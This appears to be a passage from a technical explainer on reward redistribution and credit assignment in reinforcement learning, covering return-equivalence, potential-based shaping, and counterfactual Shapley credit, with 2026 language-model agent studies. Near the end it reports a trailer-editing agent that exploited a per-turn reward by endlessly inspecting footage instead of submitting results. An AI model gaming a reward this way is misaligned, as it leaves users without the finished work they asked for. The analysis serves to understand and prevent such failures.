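Arjona-Medina and colleagues call two versions of a task *return-equivalent* if they differ only in their rewards and every policy has the same expected return in both. The versions are *strictly* return-equivalent if every episode also has the same total reward in both.

The strict condition implies the weaker one. Let r′ₜ be the redistributed reward at step t, and suppose that these rewards add up to R(τ) in every possible episode τ. Changing the rewards doesn't change how likely a policy π is to produce an episode, so with p_π(τ) for that probability,

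J′(π) = Σ p_π(τ) · Σₜ r′ₜ = Σ p_π(τ) · R(τ) = J(π),

where the outer sums run over all episodes. Every policy keeps its value, so the best policy stays the best. The proof doesn't require the rewards to go to the right steps. Nor does it require the return to be a sum of true step rewards, so it also covers a pass-or-fail verdict on a whole drive.

A fitted r̂ meets the condition only in episodes whose returns it predicts exactly. In the A, B, C example, the estimates (0.3, 1.5, 1.2) predict the return of every stored episode exactly, but they predict 18 for an all-B episode whose true return is 0. Arjona-Medina and colleagues allow the learner to redistribute either the predicted return or the observed return. Only the observed return guarantees equivalence in new episodes.

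### Paying the residual at the last step

To restore equivalence, the learner pays r̂ at every step and adds the return residual, R(τ) − Σₜ r̂(sₜ,aₜ), at the end:

| Steps of type A, B, C | Paid along the way | Final correction | Total (true return) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 4 (the data) | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| 3, 5, 4 | 13.2 | −4.2 | 9 |
| 0, 12, 0 | 18 | −18 | 0 |
| 12, 0, 0 | 3.6 | +32.4 | 36 |

The all-B policy loses at the end everything it gained along the way. Suppose the learner judges the action at step t by all the reward from that step on, without discounting. That reward is

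Σ_{k≥t} r̂ₖ + (R − Σₖ r̂ₖ) = R − Σ_{k<t} r̂ₖ.

The reconstructed rewards from step t onwards cancel, leaving the true return minus the credit given before step t. The action at step t cannot change that earlier credit, so on average errors in r̂ do not favour one action over another.

But the correct step rewards bring no advantage on average either. For this learner, r̂ changes only the amount of noise. At the last of the 12 steps, under a policy that picks each type with probability ⅓, the reward that follows the action has a standard deviation of 4.9 if the only reward is the return at the end. With the true step rewards it falls to 1.4, because the learner has already accounted for the other 11 steps. With the estimates (0.3, 1.5, 1.2) and the final correction it rises to 6.5, so the learner needs about 1.8 times as many episodes to judge the last action equally well as it would with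 no step rewards. The smooth estimates (1, 1, 1) leave it at 4.9. Wrong step rewards can therefore slow learning even when they no longer change which policy is best.

### Potential-based shaping

An older method gives the same kind of guarantee. In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell showed that a learner can add certain rewards to a task without changing its optimal policies. The designer assigns each state a number Φ(s), its *potential*, which might measure how close the state is to the goal. Moving from state s to state s′ then earns an extra

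γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor. Without discounting (γ = 1), the extra rewards in an episode are

(Φ₁ − Φ₀) + (Φ₂ − Φ₁) + … + (Φ_T − Φ_{T−1}) = Φ_T − Φ₀.

The sum telescopes, leaving only the first and last potentials. If the potential after the last step is always 0, the total changes by −Φ₀, which no policy can influence. A policy therefore gains nothing from the potential terms by going back and forth between two states.

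Adding the return residual to the last reward is a special case of potential-based shaping, where the potential is the sum of the predicted rewards r̂ so far. Each step before the last raises the potential by r̂, and the last step resets it to 0 and adds the true return. This potential depends on the history of the episode as well as on the current state.

Arjona-Medina and colleagues object that shaping keeps the original delayed reward, so learning can still be exponentially slow. The objection is fair for a fixed potential that predicts the return badly. But if the potential equals the action value of the current policy, the shaped rewards match RUDDER's ideal ones on average, and the last step contains no predictable remainder. The speed of learning therefore depends on how well the potential predicts the return.

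### An example with conversations

In *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a potential to train a language model that makes plans with a partner. In one scenario, Leo has to find out whether his colleague Maya needs him to review her slides or to present in her place. Each scenario has two versions, or worlds, that differ in one private fact, such as whether Maya can attend, and no plan is right in both. The score, given after the last turn, awards 0.8 for a plan that works and that both sides recorded identically, and 0.2 if a language-model judge finds that the conversation supports the plan.

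After each turn, the training program asks the model which plan it would record if the conversation ended there. The potential is 0.25 if that plan works in its own world. Once the private fact is available in both conversations, the potential changes by up to 0.10 depending on whether the plan from the other world would have worked too. The reward for each turn is the change in potential, except for the last turn, where it is the score minus the rewards already given.

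For potentials of 0.25 and 0.35 after the first two turns and a final score of 1, the rewards change from (0, 0, 1) to (0.25, 0.10, 0.65). If the final score were 0 instead, the last reward would be −0.35. Extra turns that leave the potential at 0.35 get zero reward, so padding the conversation with them doesn't raise the total. The Delta method of Gao and colleagues relies on a similar cancellation, but its total still depends on the score of the first step.

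Kang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on 384 conversations and tested it on 240 tasks. The model met both conditions in 20.4% of the tasks before training, 25.0% after training on the final score alone and 28.3% after training with the redistributed rewards. Moving the credit to randomly chosen turns lowered the result to 26.3%. This suggests that the timing of the credit matters, but the difference is only five tasks, and each method had one training run.

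The evidence is indirect because a program derives the potential from tentative plans, rather than a model reconstructing it from returns. The study also doesn't test what happens if the potential is badly wrong.

### When the correction comes too late

The final correction moves part of the reward back to the end of the episode, which reintroduces the delay that return decomposition was meant to remove. In *Synthetic POMDPs to Challenge Memory-Augmented RL*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of delay by postponing every reward by a fixed number of steps and giving any outstanding rewards when the episode ended, so the totals stayed the same. Performance fell as the delay grew in a task where the agent had to classify random numbers, but it did not fall steadily in CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart. A delayed correction can therefore hurt performance, but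 the effect depends on the task.

Discounting can remove the protection altogether. Suppose the discount factor is 0.99, as in RRD, and a 1,000-step episode consists only of B steps, each with an estimated reward of 1.5 and a true reward of 0. The step rewards add up to 1,500 and the final correction is −1,500. Discounted to the start of the episode, however, the step rewards are worth about 150 and the correction only about −0.07. An all-A episode is worth about 30, so training favors B by a wide margin even though every undiscounted total is correct.

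Potential-based shaping avoids this by including γ in each extra reward. A potential that stays constant at 1 then gives an extra reward of −0.01 per step, and the extra rewards still cancel in the discounted sum. But the original return also arrives at the end, so discounting shrinks it too. The all-A episode's true return of 3,000 would be worth about 0.13 at the start. The ranking is right, but the signal is very weak, so a single score at the end of a long episode needs little or no discounting. Arjona-Medina and colleagues use γ = 1 for their learning methods.

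Short-sighted estimates of an action's advantage have a similar effect even without discounting. Kang and colleagues set γ to 1, but their estimator (generalised advantage estimation) reduces the weight of later prediction errors by 5% per token, so an error 100 tokens later keeps only 0.6% of its weight. This is harmless if the learned value function already predicts the final correction. If it doesn't, the estimator counts the credit for a turn almost fully and the later deduction hardly at all.

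A critic can predict the correction only if its state contains enough of the history. Suppose the A, B, C learner keeps its estimates of (0.3, 1.5, 1.2), and half of its stored episodes have the original mix in random order while the other half are all B. The critic's only input is the position in the episode. Among the stored episodes that end in B, three quarters are all-B episodes with a correction of −18, so the average correction is −13.5. At the last step, the critic therefore learns a value of 1.5 − 13.5 = −12 for B and 1.2 for C.

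At the other 11 steps, B still has the highest value because the critic cannot link those steps to the deduction at the end. The new policy takes B 11 times and then C, and again earns nothing. Recording the step counts in the state would let the critic make that link. A policy-gradient method that uses the full undiscounted reward of fresh episodes would not need the counts.

Some learning rules leave out the correction by design. If a redistribution is optimal in Arjona-Medina and colleagues' sense, the expected future reward after every step is zero, so one of their rules values actions by the immediate redistributed reward alone. With the estimates above, a policy trained with that rule would choose B however large the final deduction was. Their second rule also estimates the remaining future reward. It works better when the redistribution is imperfect, but the learner then has to predict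 delayed rewards again.

The correction also protects only against errors in episodes that the learner has run. In the original A, B, C data all residuals are 0, so a critic trained on those episodes does not steer the policy away from B. The −18 appears only after the policy has tried it, so it never appears in offline learning.

### Recomputing credit for the current policy

*RREDCoT* computes its credits directly from the language model it trains, so it needs no separate reward model that can go out of date. It divides a solution into segments, mostly at line breaks, and merges neighbouring segments in which the model's next-word predictions had little uncertainty. After each segment, it computes the current model's probabilities for the correct reference answer and for a reference solution. The segment's credit is the change in the sum of these two probabilities. It then normalises the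 credits.

Before that final step, the credits telescope to the total change in the two probabilities, which can differ from the score. If the normalised credits sum to 1 and each segment receives that share of the actual score, the segment rewards add up to the score and return equivalence holds.

Recomputing the credits keeps them current as the policy changes but doesn't make them accurate. *RREDCoT* shows that estimating the value from a limited set of reference solutions tends to underestimate it, because other ways to succeed are left out. In an invented example, a segment begins a valid alternative proof and raises the chance of success from 0.6 to 0.9, but lowers the probability of the reference proof from 0.3 to 0.05. The value part of its credit is then −0.25 instead of +0.3. *RREDCoT* acknowledges that such differences in estimated value can be meaningless when a problem has several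 very different solutions, and assumes that this is rare in mathematics.

Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, instead estimate credit by rerunning episodes with some of the actions changed:

1. Run the policy and record the episode and its return Y.
2. Choose a subset of steps and replace their actions with fresh choices from a baseline policy.
3. Simulate the new episode. Wherever its state and action match the original, reuse the recorded result, so that luck affects both episodes equally.
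4. Subtract the new return from Y.

An action's *Shapley value* measures how much more return the episode loses when the baseline policy replaces that action as well as the actions at some subset of the other steps. It is a weighted average of this extra loss over all such subsets. In practice, the program samples a few subsets. The values add up to Y − Y₀, where Y₀ is the return when the baseline policy chooses every action.

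With a fixed baseline policy, the expected total of the credits is J(π) − J(π_base). This shifts every policy's value by the same amount, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. During training, however, Li and colleagues use the current policy as its own baseline. The expected total is then J(π) − J(π) = 0 for every policy, so it doesn't distinguish better policies from worse ones. The credits can only guide the next update, and the learner must recompute them after the policy changes.

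Li and colleagues also state that weighting each action's update by that action's own credit gives the same expected update as weighting it by the return. A two-step example suggests that this holds exactly only for the total credit. In the example, the first action chooses with equal probability between a worthless branch and one where the second action decides whether the return is 0 or 1. The second action receives only three quarters of the credit for its effect, because some of the simulated episodes move to the worthless branch, where it makes no difference. The remaining quarter goes to the first action. The update still points in the right direction here, but it is smaller than it would be if weighted by the sum of the credits.

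Shapley credits leave no fitted step reward to exploit as long as the simulations run to the end. To save time, the method can replace the rest of a simulation with a learned value. Li and colleagues show that the resulting error in a credit is at most

2γ(1 − λ)/(1 − γλ)

times the largest error of the value function, where λ = 1 means no replacement. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95 the factor is about 1.7. The largest error can occur in states that training has hardly visited, so unfamiliar behaviour becomes a risk again.

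The experiments used small tasks with finitely many states. In a 100-step task where one branch rewards skill and the other luck, several methods did as well as Shapley credit or better without added reward noise. With added noise of standard deviation 3, Shapley credit succeeded more often than all ten alternatives, including RUDDER. In another task, the agent earns a reward of 1 if every action in a chain is correct, and less than half of that if it takes a shortcut. The agent learned this task in fewer episodes with Shapley credit but used more simulation in total, because each real episode came with 16 simulated ones. Shapley credit also needs a simulator that can continue from changed actions, which a chemist testing real molecules doesn't have.

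### Fading out the step rewards

A learner can also use step rewards early in training and then remove them. Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026) tested this in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* with a language-model agent that edits film trailers. Their step rewards came from a language-model judge, so the study provides only indirect evidence about rewards reconstructed from returns.

The agent, Qwen3.5-9B, trained on 716 tasks from 43 films and was tested on 81 tasks from six other films. The tasks were of four types: choosing shots (Content Selection), ordering them (Narrative Sequencing), trimming them (Rough Cut), and adding sound and transitions (Fine Cut). At the end of each run, the agent received an outcome score between 0 and 1. For the first two types, a program computed the score by comparing the result with the released trailer. The Rough Cut score combined such a comparison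 with judgments from a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the Fine Cut score used only the model's judgments.

For the step rewards, a different model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored every turn three times. It gave +1 for demonstrable progress, 0 for routine work and −1 for an error. The training algorithm ran eight attempts at each task and weighted each turn by

outcome advantage + λ · process advantage.

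The outcome advantage compares an attempt's final score with those of the other attempts. The process advantage compares a turn's score with the scores at the same turn number in the other attempts. Zhao and colleagues compared λ = 0 and a fixed λ = 0.5 with a schedule that kept λ at 0.5 until update 20 of 50 and then reduced it as

0.5 · (1 − (u − 20)/10)³

until it reached 0 at update 30, where u is the number of the update.

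| Training | Content Selection | Narrative Sequencing | Rough Cut | Fine Cut | Overall | Unfinished runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.657 | 0.303 | 0.205 | 0.152 | 0.284 | 1.5% |
| Outcome only | 0.821 | 0.500 | 0.356 | 0.201 | 0.413 | 0.3% |
| Fixed step-reward weight | 0.482 | about 0.46 | 0.276 | 0.239 | 0.334 | 44.1% |
| Weight decayed to zero | 0.804 | 0.552 | 0.348 | 0.293 | 0.447 | 6.2% |

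With the fixed weight, the process reward kept rising after update 30 while the outcome score fell. The final agent averaged 82 turns and 166 tool calls per run, compared with 45 turns and 52 calls after training on outcomes alone. It kept inspecting the footage and often ran out of budget before submitting a result. The scoring rule may have encouraged this, because finding new information could earn +1, while writing the final file could count as routine work and earn 0. If so, the reward was badly specified, and even perfectly accurate scoring would have discouraged the agent from finishing.

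Reducing the weight to zero removed this incentive, and from update 30 on the agent trained only on the outcome score. The early step rewards still influenced the final policy, because they determined where outcome-only training started. Some of that influence was useful. The agent looked at more images than one trained only on the outcome score throughout, and it did much better on Fine Cut, which accounts for most of the overall gain. Before training, Fine Cut runs contained the most even mixture of good and bad turns, so scoring each turn separately probably added more information there.

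Some of the influence was harmful, or at least hard to undo. The share of unfinished runs remained about 20 times as high as with outcome rewards alone, and the scores for Content Selection and Rough Cut were slightly lower. The largest gain was on the one task type whose outcome score depended entirely on a language model's verdict, so better editing is not the only possible explanation.

Unlike the final correction, a decaying weight still lets the policy gain reward from errors in the step rewards while they are in use. It relies on ending their use before the damage is hard to reverse. Zhao and colleagues chose the interval from update 20 to 30 after seeing the fixed-weight run go wrong, and a new task might need a different one. They trained each version once, so although repeating the test four times reduces the noise in the scores, it can't show how much the results would vary between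 training runs.
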